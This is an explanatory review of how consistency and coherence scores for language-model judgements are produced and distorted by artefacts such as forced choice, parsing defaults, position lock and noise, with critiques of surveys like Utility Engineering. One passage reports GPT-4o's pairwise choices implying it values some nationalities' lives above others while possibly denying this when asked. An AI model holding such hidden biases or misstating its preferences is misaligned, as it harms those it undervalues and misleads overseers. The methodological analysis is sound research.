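# Measurement artefacts in consistency evaluations of language model judgements

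## How a consistency score is produced

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Researchers ask such models survey questions, such as which of two outcomes they would prefer or what they would do in a dilemma, and then score how well the answers agree with one another. Consistency is the general term for this agreement, whether the answers concern the same question, a reworded version of it, or several logically related questions. Coherence is the narrower term for consistency across different choices, as when all of a model's choices fit one ranking. People care about these scores because they bear on whether a model has values at all. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

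The field has no agreed definition of consistency. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work published since 2019 and found that some authors define the term to suit one experiment, some define it very broadly, and others leave it undefined. Two papers can therefore both report "consistency" for the same model but have measured different things with different procedures.

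### From question to score

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe the whole procedure in unusual detail in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They surveyed 28 models on 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. In one of the dilemmas they wrote by hand, a friend who is addicted to gambling is about to squander all their money, and the model is asked whether it would let the friend gamble or freeze the friend's account.

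The first decision is how to word the question and which answers to allow. Scherrer and colleagues wrote three templates. One labels the actions A and B and asks for a letter, one asks the model to repeat its preferred action word for word, and one asks whether it prefers the first action to the second, yes or no. Each template appears with the actions in both orders, which makes six question forms. All six are forced choice, meaning that the model must pick a listed option and has no neutral one such as "equal preference" or "depends". Some models still refused or hedged (answered without committing), so the researchers added an instruction forbidding replies that begin with "I cannot". Forced choice can hide how often a model would give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could choose a neutral option, and they did so in between 48.2% and 100% of replies to direct questions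 about preferences, depending on the model.

The prompt then goes into the model, which works in tokens, chunks of text the size of a short word or less. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose that after "Answer:" the token "A" gets 0.60, "B" gets 0.30, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10, including the "I" that opens "I cannot". A researcher who can see these numbers may rescale the probabilities of the two letters to 0.67 and 0.33, which leaves the would-be refusals out of the result. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities of the option letters in this way for their multiple-choice questions.

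Scherrer and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer by drawing sample replies and counting them, because several companies do not expose token probabilities. Temperature is the setting that flattens (high) or sharpens (low) the probabilities before the program draws a token. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. They used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, and collected ten replies per question form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear-cut ones. These small samples make the estimates noisy. If the true probability is one half, the observed share has a standard error of 0.16 with ten replies and 0.22 with five. This noise averages out of a mean preference over hundreds of scenarios, but not out of a measure of disagreement between question forms, because chance differences between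 forms add to the disagreement on average.

Next, a program has to map each reply to an action. The researchers' program looked for an exact match, then for common variants of the expected answer, then for matching word stems. It excluded replies that fitted neither action, and if a question form yielded no valid replies, the researchers entered a probability of 0.5. This rule is reasonable but can give odd results when few replies are valid. A model that refuses nine times and replies "freeze" once gets a probability of 1.0 for freezing. If it refuses all ten times, it gets 0.5, the same as a model that chooses each action equally often. For most of the 28 models, about 1% of replies or fewer were invalid, so the rule probably changed their averages little, but smaller models had higher rates of invalid replies.

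Scherrer and colleagues then pooled the six forms by averaging them with equal weights. They acknowledge that the weights are the analyst's choice, because nobody knows how often each way of asking a question occurs naturally. Averaging over the two option orders is called counterbalancing. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) do this for A-or-B prompts in *Utility Engineering* before fitting a utility to each outcome.

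Only now is there something to score. Scherrer and colleagues compute two quantities. Question-form consistency is

QF-C = 1 − average over forms of KL(answers in that form ‖ pooled answers),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, QF-C runs from 0 to 1. The second quantity, QF-E, is the average entropy within a form. It is 0 if the model always picks the same action when the form stays fixed, 1 if it splits 50-50, and about 0.7 for an 80-20 split.

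Suppose two models face the gambling dilemma in six forms. The first freezes the account every time in three forms and never in the other three, while the second splits 50-50 in all six. Both have a pooled probability of 0.5, so both look undecided from that figure alone. But the first has QF-C = 0 and QF-E = 0, because its answer is certain within each form but depends on the wording. The second has QF-C = 1 and QF-E = 1, so it counts as perfectly consistent even though it chooses at random every time.

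Real models also split this way. On the clear-cut scenarios, six models, all among the smallest in the survey, had unusually uncertain pooled answers. Three of them, from OpenAI's older text series, were certain within each form but changed their answer between forms. The other three, a small Flan-T5 and two small BLOOMZ models, were steady across forms but uncertain within each. Small models are less certain by the pooled measure, but it doesn't distinguish between these two unrelated behaviours.

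The kind of model affects what the procedure measures. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, and often to decline some of them. In reasoning mode, a model writes out its working before it answers. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changes both the prompt wording and the readout (how the researcher takes an answer from the model) along with the mode. With reasoning off, the prompt tells the model to reply with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, the prompt invites the model to think the question through, and the researchers extract the letter that follows "Answer:".

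### Kinds of consistency

Researchers can compare a model's answers across repeats of an identical prompt, option orders, paraphrases, answer formats (such as a letter or a short essay), or logically related choices. The last comparison can test negation, where reversing the question should reverse the answer, and transitivity, where a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A common transitivity score is the cycle rate, the share of option triples in which the preferences are circular. Novikova and colleagues distinguish tests that vary the input from tests that resample the output, and warn that resampling at high temperature may exaggerate inconsistency because the model draws tokens it would not normally produce.

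A good result on one of these comparisons does not guarantee a good result on the others, because each is sensitive to a different fault. Greedy decoding makes repeats agree almost automatically, whatever the model's leanings. A model with position lock, which gives the same answer letter in both orders regardless of the options' content, can be perfectly consistent across repeats but is inconsistent across orders. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" to one dilemma in 20 of 20 draws, and again in 20 of 20 with the options swapped, so the counterbalanced average is exactly 0.50.

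A model can also score poorly on repeat agreement and well on transitivity. If it picks its favourite of any two outcomes with probability 0.7, two repeats of the same question agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Its majority choices may still fit a single ranking, with no cycles.

Moore and colleagues measured several kinds of consistency on the same models, using a divergence that is 0 when the answers match and about 0.46 when a model with two options switches completely from one to the other. Across related questions on one topic, the tuned Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19, its base version 0.12, and human participants 0.29. The base model therefore looks more consistent than the tuned one, and both look more consistent than people. Across paraphrases, however, the tuned Llama 3 did better than its base version, unlike the other tuned models. The topic averages also hide differences between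 topics. The base model scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights, while the tuned model scored 0.4 and 0. Because the measure compares probability distributions, a base model that only slightly favours one answer on every question could still score as consistent.

### No format is the ground truth

Perfect consistency would not show that a model's answers are right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions with an answer key, using ten kinds of variation. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Nearly 90% of all answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, so high consistency was less common among wrong answers. The paper's counts imply an error rate of about 6% among the highly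 consistent answers and 34% among the rest. Consistency is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but not proof, and value questions have no answer key to check against.

The evidence gives little basis for treating one answer format as the real one and departures from it as error. *GYROval* (2026) collects studies of forced choice with differing results. In one, answers moved closer to uniformly random once the researchers had corrected for option order and labels. In another, cultural alignment effects grew stronger without the closed list of options. Moore and colleagues found that results with and without a closed list were fairly close.

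Won and colleagues hold that there is "no single ground truth to recover" but that some readings are still plainly invalid, which seems the most defensible position. They score decisiveness, meaning how far a model's choice probabilities lie from 50-50, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 through a client that left it little room to reason and 0.63 with reasoning enabled. They reject 0.06 as a measure of the model's decisiveness because in that condition it was locked to a letter on all 18 dilemmas, but they do not claim that 0.63 is the true value.

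### Artefacts that can imitate a trend

A measurement artefact is a change in a score that comes from the measuring procedure and not from the property the score is meant to track. Missing one leads to the mistake that *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls "auxiliary oversight", which is assuming that every failed test shows a lack of competence, even when something incidental caused the failure. For example, a student who knows the material may be too nervous to show it.

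An artefact can create or hide a scaling trend (a reported change in a score with model size or general capability) only if its effect differs with model size. Suppose a small model's true consistency is 70% and a large model's is 80%. A procedure that adds 10 points to both scores gives 80% and 90%, which are both wrong but still 10 points apart. A procedure that takes 20 points from the small model's score and 2 from the large model's gives 50% and 78%, so 18 points of the 28-point gap come from the procedure. A procedure that takes 10 points from the large model's score alone removes the gap.

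In an invented example, a city has money left over and can either plant street trees or repair the library. A small model and a large model each answer the question 20 times, ten times with each option listed first. Each model's consistency score is the share of its replies that pick the option it chose more often.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies for the trees | 12 | 17 |
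| Replies for the library | 0 | 3 |
| Replies the program cannot parse | 8 | 0 |
| Score if unparseable replies drop out | 12/12 = 100% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Score if every reply counts | 12/20 = 60% | 17/20 = 85% |

The small model scores 15 points higher than the large one under the first rule and 25 points lower under the second. The choice of rule moves the small model's score by 40 points and leaves the large model's unchanged, because only the small model produced replies that the rules treat differently. Under the method of Scherrer and colleagues, two replies can also change which model scores higher. Suppose ten of the small model's twelve valid replies came from the first option order and two from the second. The method gives the trees a probability of 1.0. If those last two replies had also failed to parse, the second order would get the default 0.5, the average across the two orders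 would fall to 0.75, and the small model would drop below the large one.

There is evidence from tests of ability that real procedures burden small models more than large ones. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) gave 13 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters harder and easier versions of the same tests. In one comparison, the harder version required the model to produce the answer, while the easier version only required it to give the answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In the other, the harder version asked the model a question about a sentence, while the easier version used the probability the model gave the sentence. The harder versions reduced performance less in larger models. This interaction with size was statistically significant in three of four domains, but in the Pythia family the reduction varied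 little with size in most of the tests.

Those tasks have right answers and the models are old, so applying the result to value questions is an inference, though a plausible one. An A-or-B prompt requires a model to match letters to their contents and reply in a fixed format, and a model that fails at either will look inconsistent whatever its leanings. Moore and colleagues saw order bias in most of their models below 34 billion parameters, and they chose not to test whether their findings hold across model sizes because the small models formatted their answers badly.

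A scoring rule can also affect models unequally even when it applies the same arithmetic to all of them. Suppose an item counts as consistent only if five paraphrases all get the same answer, and each paraphrase independently gets the model's usual answer with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The share of consistent items is then about 17%, 33% and 59%, so equal increases in that probability raise the share by 16 and then 26 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that the jumps smooth out under continuous metrics. However, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites later work by Du and colleagues in which a tipping point remained even with continuous metrics. Unlike the treatment of unparseable replies, a rule of this kind can exaggerate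 or understate a trend but cannot reverse the order of two models on the same item.

A model's training history can also affect its consistency score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that models differ in how much their training drew on knowledge of the evaluation tasks, and that this confounds both comparisons between models and claims about emergent abilities. A model with more practice at multiple-choice questions may give answers that are easier to parse and be less likely to pick the same letter regardless of content. If the larger or more capable models in a sample have also had more of this practice, consistency will rise with size or capability partly for that reason.

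## Surveys across models that report greater coherence at larger scale

Much of the later work on coherence tests a claim that Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025. They hold that a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and gives preferred outcomes higher ones, can describe the preferences of large language models, and does so more accurately as the models get larger. From this they conclude that models have formed their own value systems. A second version, with the same claim and an added comparison with random answers, appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

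Preferences over a list of outcomes fit a utility function if they are transitive and complete. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The survey measures each condition separately and also measures the overall fit.

### Collecting the choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence or less, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each forced-choice prompt, they listed two outcomes as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They drew ten replies in each option order at temperature 1, then converted the 20 replies into a share for each outcome. The paper doesn't say how they handled replies that named neither option, or how common these were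 in each model.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers chose pairs adaptively. They began with a random set in which every outcome appears twice, fitted utilities to the answers, and then added pairs in batches of 500. In each batch, they favoured pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. The final set has 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and about 179,000 replies per model. This method is efficient because a choice between outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, provides very little information. However, each model answers a different set of pairs, which depends on its own earlier answers. The researchers tested the fit on a separate set of randomly chosen pairs.

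The text reports 18 open models (whose weights anyone can download) and 5 proprietary ones. An appendix to the conference version lists 28 open models for "most experiments", so it is not always clear which models each plot includes. The smallest model has half a billion parameters and the largest open one has 405 billion.

### Turning choices into utilities

A model rarely gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, so the researchers needed a statistical model that tolerates some noise. They used a Thurstonian utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

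P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The same difference in mean utility can predict more or less consistent choices, depending on the variances. In an example with invented values for two outcomes from the list, receiving a horse has a mean utility of 0.2, receiving a furnished apartment in New York has a mean utility of 1.0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.8 and the denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the predicted probability of choosing the apartment is Φ(0.8) = 0.79, or about 16 replies in 20. If both variances were 2, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would drop to Φ(0.4) = 0.66, or about 13 in 20.

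The fitting program adjusts 500 means and 500 variances to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed shares. When a model has position lock on a pair, the observed share is exactly one half, so the program treats the model as indifferent between the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that this treatment is correct.

### Confidence, cycles and fit

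The measure for completeness is average confidence. A model's confidence on a pair of outcomes is the share of its replies that pick the outcome it chooses more often, so the lowest possible value is 50%. GPT-4o averages 90.3%. A simulated model that picks "A" or "B" at random averages 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random picks rarely split exactly ten to ten. On average they land about 1.8 picks away from an even split, which adds 9 points. A model with complete position lock would score 50%, lower than the random model, although its answers are perfectly predictable.

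Average confidence measures decisiveness, and Mazeika and colleagues write that it leaves open whether the preferences are "coherent or merely random arrangements". A model could be 100% confident on every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also report that position lock becomes rare in larger models, so part of the rise in confidence probably comes from answers beginning to depend on the content of the options. The average also covers pairs that the program picked adaptively because the model seemed close to indifferent, so it is probably lower than an average over random pairs, by an amount that may differ from model to model.

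For transitivity, the researchers drew random triples of outcomes and computed the cycle rate. They say it falls below 1% for the largest models, but the conference version gives GPT-4o a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, or about 2.5%, so the claim must refer to other models. The random answerer's −0.484 is about 33%, although choosing a winner at random for each pair would produce cycles in only 25% of triples. Ties may account for some of this difference, because a random answerer splits ten to ten on 18% of pairs, but the researchers don't explain how they counted ties. These details are too small to undermine the contrast between 33% and 2.5%, but they would matter more when comparing two models with similar rates.

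The headline claim is based on held-out accuracy. The researchers label each held-out pair with the outcome the model chose more often and count how often the fitted utilities predict that label. GPT-4o reaches 92.0% and the random answerer 50.3%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices have a lot of structure, since utilities fitted to noise would not predict new pairs.

Held-out accuracy is weaker evidence about the difference between a small model and a large one, because it also depends on decisiveness. Suppose two models rank all 500 outcomes identically, but on a typical pair one picks its favourite with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.55. With 20 replies, the first model's majority almost never contradicts its ranking. The second model's majority contradicts its ranking 25% of the time and ties another 16%. Even perfectly fitted utilities would often fail to predict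 those labels, so the second model would score as less coherent despite having the same ranking. The random baseline doesn't rule this out, because it represents a model with no preferences rather than weak ones.

### Lotteries, means and open answers

Some further tests examine more directly whether a model reasons about consequences. One checks whether the model follows expected utility, the rule that a gamble's utility should equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues put gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, into the same pairwise choices as ordinary outcomes, then fitted a utility to each. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and nothing has −0.8, the gamble should have a utility of −0.1. If the choices imply 0.2, the error is 0.3. The average error is smaller in more capable models, even when the prompt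 gives no probabilities, as when a party's victory in the 2028 US presidential election is compared with victories by individual candidates.

These results are a stricter test of coherence than the cycle rate, because a model could rank everything consistently and still value gambles incorrectly. But the error also includes noise in the fitted utilities, which is likely to be greater in a model that answers erratically. A small model could therefore have a larger error than a big one without handling probabilities any worse.

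The test of instrumental value checks whether a model values things as means to an end. It uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If the promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard is worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Instrumentality loss is the mismatch that remains after finding the values of the endings that best reproduce the model's utilities for all four states. The loss is lower in more capable models.

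This test has the best control in the survey. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the loss was much higher and no longer fell as capability increased. The low losses therefore aren't merely the result of a flexible fit. But the model may favour both hard work and promotions because people write approvingly of both, without connecting them. Realistic scenarios can't rule this out, because most of them pair a good means with a good end.

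Utility maximisation is the only one of these measures that doesn't use the A-or-B format. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. It was more than 60% of the time for the largest models, and 36.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper doesn't give the number of options per question, so the chance rate is unknown. Still, a tendency to favour one letter can't easily explain on its own why free answers agree with a ranking built from letter choices, so this result is more persuasive than another A-or-B measure would be.

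Agreement across formats has limits, though. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about numbers of lives saved in different countries, its pairwise choices implied that it valued some nationalities more than others. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. They regard the pairwise choices as revealing hidden values, but the discrepancy also shows that a model can be coherent within one question format and contradict itself in another.

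Another test asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The answers of more capable models fit a hyperbolic curve more closely, meaning that the discount rate falls as the delay grows. The main analysis leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. This is sensible for describing the curve's shape, but it removes the least consistent models from the sample, so the result is weak evidence about whether consistency rises with capability.

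### What "scale" means in the plots

Mazeika and colleagues usually describe their trends as effects of scale or size, but almost all of their plots put the model's MMLU score on the horizontal axis. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so these plots show a trend with capability.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Cycle rate (logarithm) | −0.79 |
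| Held-out accuracy of fitted utilities | 0.76 |
| Expected-utility error, probabilities stated | −0.87 |
| Expected-utility error, probabilities left implicit | −0.68 |
| Instrumentality loss, realistic scenarios | −0.56 |
| Instrumentality loss, unrealistic scenarios | 0.13 |
| Utility maximisation in open answers | 0.87 |

Larger models tend to be more capable, but not always. When the researchers sort models by MMLU score, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters ranks above Llama 2 with 13 billion. A trend across MMLU scores could therefore reflect better training data or more instruction tuning as much as the number of parameters.

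Using MMLU raises a further problem because the test and the preference questions share a multiple-choice format. A model that has trouble matching letters to options will score low on MMLU and also look incoherent, so MMLU scores and measured coherence would correlate even if all the models had equally orderly preferences. The survey cannot separate this effect from a real rise in coherence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' argument about practice on test tasks also applies, since practice with multiple-choice questions would improve both scores.

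The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. With a correlation of 0.76, a linear fit on MMLU scores accounts for 57% of the variation in held-out accuracy. Many of the models come from the same few families and share training methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

One analysis compares Llama models of three sizes, using linear probes (simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity) to predict the fitted utilities. The probes did little better than chance in the model with 1 billion parameters and were more accurate at 8 billion and 70 billion. Three models from one developer are weak evidence of a trend. The probes are also trained on each model's own A-or-B choices, so if the small model's choices are noisy, a probe will fail whether or not the model represents utilities internally.

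### The robustness checks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities survive changes to the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, introduced typos, and reworded the question. They also replaced A and B with other labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and placed the question after long extracts from software engineering work. In each case they correlated the mean utilities from different versions of the prompt, and they describe all the correlations as high. They ran a similar check on temperature.

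A correlation between mean utilities is weaker evidence about single choices than it may seem. If two sets of utilities are normally distributed and correlate at 0.95, they put a randomly chosen pair of outcomes in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π, or about 90%, so about one pair in ten is reversed. At a correlation of 0.99, about one pair in 22 is reversed. The reversals fall mostly on pairs with similar utilities, so a high correlation is good evidence that the overall rankings agree but much weaker evidence that close decisions do.

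The bigger limitation for the scaling claim is that these checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are both fairly capable. They support the view that GPT-4o has a stable ranking of outcomes, but they can't rule out that a half-billion-parameter model would be more coherent under a different prompt. Readers would need to rule that out to trust the reported increase in coherence with scale.

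The researchers acknowledge a different problem with comparing models, which is that the outcomes are changes to the world, but the prompt doesn't describe the world's current state, so each model's answers depend on its own assumptions. If a model's answers assume that a cure for cancer already exists, it may assign little value to the discovery of one. The researchers report that this caused little distortion in practice. Later attempts to reproduce the increase in coherence with scale using other instruments have had mixed results.

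### Decisiveness across model generations

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) surveyed 22 models on 302 moral dilemmas adapted from the ambiguous scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues. In each dilemma, one of the two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". They used the same six question forms and sampling as the earlier survey, and switched reasoning off. The models were mostly decisive, whereas Scherrer and colleagues had found models more uncertain on such dilemmas.

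Their measure of indecision is boundary mass, the share of dilemmas on which a model chooses the rule-breaking action with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. They conclude that newer and larger models are more decisive, and suggest that models develop "stronger, more fixed moral priors" as they grow. The group averages below come from the 108 dilemmas that exist in every version they wrote. The model counts are based on the sizes and training data they list. They list neither for the proprietary models, and no training data for the Mistral family.

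| Group | Models | Boundary mass | Shift when consequences are spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion parameters | 11 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 2 | 0.056 | 0.121 |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 0.065 | 0.117 |
| Under 5 trillion training tokens | 3 | 0.275 | 0.057 |
| 5 to 20 trillion | 6 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| Over 20 trillion | 2 | 0.065 | 0.132 |

The evidence for an effect of size is thin. Only four models have a stated size above 10 billion parameters, and the two largest are successive versions of DeepSeek-V3. Boundary mass doesn't fall between the two upper size groups, which differ by about one dilemma in 108.

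Grouping the models by amount of training data suggests that something other than size affects how decisive they are. The three models with the least training data all have 7 billion parameters, and the two with the most, both from the Qwen3 family, have 4 and 8 billion. Boundary mass is 0.275 in the first group and 0.065 in the second, and the two small Qwen3 models are as decisive as the DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters. The groups also differ in age and tuning, so the amount of data may not be the cause, but the comparison fits a trend with model generation better than a trend with size.

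Later training also affects boundary mass. Three models in the survey share the base model Mistral 7B and differ only in their later training. Two of them, Zephyr and OpenHermes, have lower boundary mass than the third, Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Sauter and Schirmer think training on human preferences probably explains why the proprietary models are so decisive, since it may penalise non-committal answers.

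The scoring rules account for part of the pattern. The researchers kept the default of 0.5 for templates without a valid reply, so a model that refuses a dilemma in all three templates counts as undecided. If it refuses in two templates and always follows the moral rule in the third, its probability of breaking the rule is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.33 instead of 0. Most models had few refused or invalid replies, but Llama 2 7B, which is in the least decisive group, had many more. The default can't explain the whole gap, because the boundary masses in that group were fairly similar.

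### When a changed verdict is not an inconsistency

Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variants of each dilemma. In one example, a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The consequentialist variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variant describes the hostages' screams, and the relational one makes them the reader's family. Nearly all models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

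A test that treated the original and the consequentialist variant as two wordings of one question would wrongly count these shifts as inconsistency if the added sentence gives the model a reason to change its answer. Someone who refuses to kill the leader to save the hostages, but agrees after learning that he would commit more crimes, has not contradicted themselves. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, spelling out the consequences also raised the rate of rule-breaking choices, by 8 percentage points. The emotional variant is harder to classify because it makes the suffering more vivid without changing what either action would achieve.

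A model can also be both decisive and responsive. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely near 50-50 on the original dilemmas but often reversed their verdicts in the emotional or consequentialist variants. Counting reversals alone would not distinguish them from a model whose verdicts vary at random. It can also make a more decisive model look more consistent when it responds just as much, because a 10-point increase reverses a verdict that starts at 45% but not one that starts at 10%.

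Sauter and Schirmer say that sensitivity to all three kinds of context increases with scale. Their averages support this for the emotional variants, where the shift rises from 0.046 in the group of smallest models to 0.092 in the group of largest models, and for the relational variants, where it rises from 0.031 to 0.107. For consequences it rises from 0.108 to 0.117, which is negligible given that the smallest models vary among themselves by about 0.046. So larger models in this sample were more decisive but not noticeably more responsive to consequences.

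Some of the shift attributed to responsiveness could come from the added words or from the mere mention of a point in favour of one action. The consequentialist variants are about ten words longer than the originals, and the researchers had no control condition that added morally irrelevant text. Random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain all of the shifts, because their direction is consistent, but only such a control could show how much of each shift is a response to the consequences.

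## Statistical analysis of how noise and pooling affect transitivity scores

A model can have one fixed ranking and still produce circular preferences, because random variation in its answers sometimes reverses a comparison. Suppose a model's true order is A, B, C, and on each pair it picks the lower-ranked option with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles. In one, the model ranks A over B and B over C correctly but picks C over A, which has probability (1 − e)²e. In the other, it gets only the comparison of A and C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding them gives

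cycle rate = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The cycle rate is 25% when e is 0.5, 9% when e is 0.1, and about 1% when e is 0.01. The rate can therefore fall because judgements become more decisive, even if the underlying order stays the same.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. Models usually make fewer errors on options that are far apart, which lowers the rate of cycles. If e is 0.1 for the two neighbouring pairs but 0.01 for A against C, cycles appear in 1.8% of triples instead of 9%.

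### Cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 replies per pair, so the effect of noise on their cycle rate depends on whether a "preference" means one reply or the majority of 20. The table shows the formula's results for both cases, with ties settled by a coin flip.

| Chance that a reply picks the higher-ranked option | Cycle rate, single replies | Cycle rate, majorities of 20 |
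|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 24% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 9% | under 0.001% |

Taking the majority of repeated answers removes a lot of noise from decisive models but little from indecisive ones. With majorities, the cycle rate falls by a factor of about 100 as decisiveness rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the ranking behind the answers stays the same.

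If all pairs were equally hard, GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% would imply a cycle rate of about 9% when each pair is judged by a single reply, and almost zero when it is judged by the majority of several replies. The reported rate is about 2.5%. Pairs vary in difficulty, so noise around a single ranking could produce this rate under either method. With majorities, it would be enough for the model to split 60-40 on all three pairs in one triple out of six.

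Growing decisiveness alone would thus produce the reported fall in cycle rates, and Mazeika and colleagues report that confidence does rise with capability. The two trends should therefore not count as independent evidence of coherence. Small and large models may still differ in how orderly their preferences are, but the cycle rate can't show whether they do. A useful control would be to simulate choices from each model's own fitted utilities and check whether the real choices contain more cycles than the simulated ones.

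The survey plots the logarithm of the cycle rate, which makes the trend harder to read because it stretches differences between models that are already decisive. Reducing e from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the base-10 logarithm by 0.96, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 moves it by only 0.44. Position lock also makes the trend harder to read. A model locked on all three pairs of a triple splits its replies ten to ten on each, so its cycle rate depends entirely on the rule for ties. That rate is 25% if a coin flip settles them and zero if a tie doesn't count as a preference. Small models are locked more often, so the choice of rule affects them most.

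### Larger sets of options

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measure transitivity by sampling sets of K items and reporting the share in which the model's choices contain no cycle of any length. They had ten models compare summaries by coherence, documents by relevance, and events by time. They varied K on the summaries and found that the score fell as K grew.

This would happen even if nothing about the model changed. A set of K items has N = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^N possible patterns of choices, of which only K! are rankings. (The paper mistakenly gives the number of patterns as 2^K, but five items would then have 32 patterns and 120 rankings.) If a model has a true ranking and errs with probability e on each pair, the chance of a cycle-free set is the sum of e^d(1 − e)^(N−d) over all K! rankings, where d is the number of pairs on which each ranking differs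 from the true one.

| Items in the set | Random choices | e = 0.1 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 5 | 12% | 55% | 94% |
| 7 | 0.24% | 22% | 86% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2.5% | 70% |

The gap between the two noisy models is 8 points with three items and 39 points with five. Larger sets separate models more clearly, as Liu and colleagues observe, but a difference in noise alone can cause this separation. Scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

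Other results from Liu and colleagues suggest that noise matters in practice. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how often each model's answers matched its majority answer. On all three tasks, models whose answers matched more often were also more transitive.

Position lock can raise the transitivity score. The algorithm in the paper asks about each pair in only one order, with the earlier item on the list as option A, so a model that always answers "A" ranks the items in list order and never produces a cycle. Mistral 7B scored 95.1% for transitivity over five summaries, but it made the same choice after the researchers swapped the options only 59.9% of the time, when random choice would give 50%. Gemma 2 9B had almost the same transitivity score, 94.8%, but made the same choice after the swap 78.1% of the time. Part of Mistral's transitivity score may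 therefore come from position.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Since models answer probabilistically, researchers need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. Let P(A,B) be the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires P(A,C) to be at least one half, while strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. Both allow noise, but the strong version also requires choices to be at least as reliable when the options are further apart.

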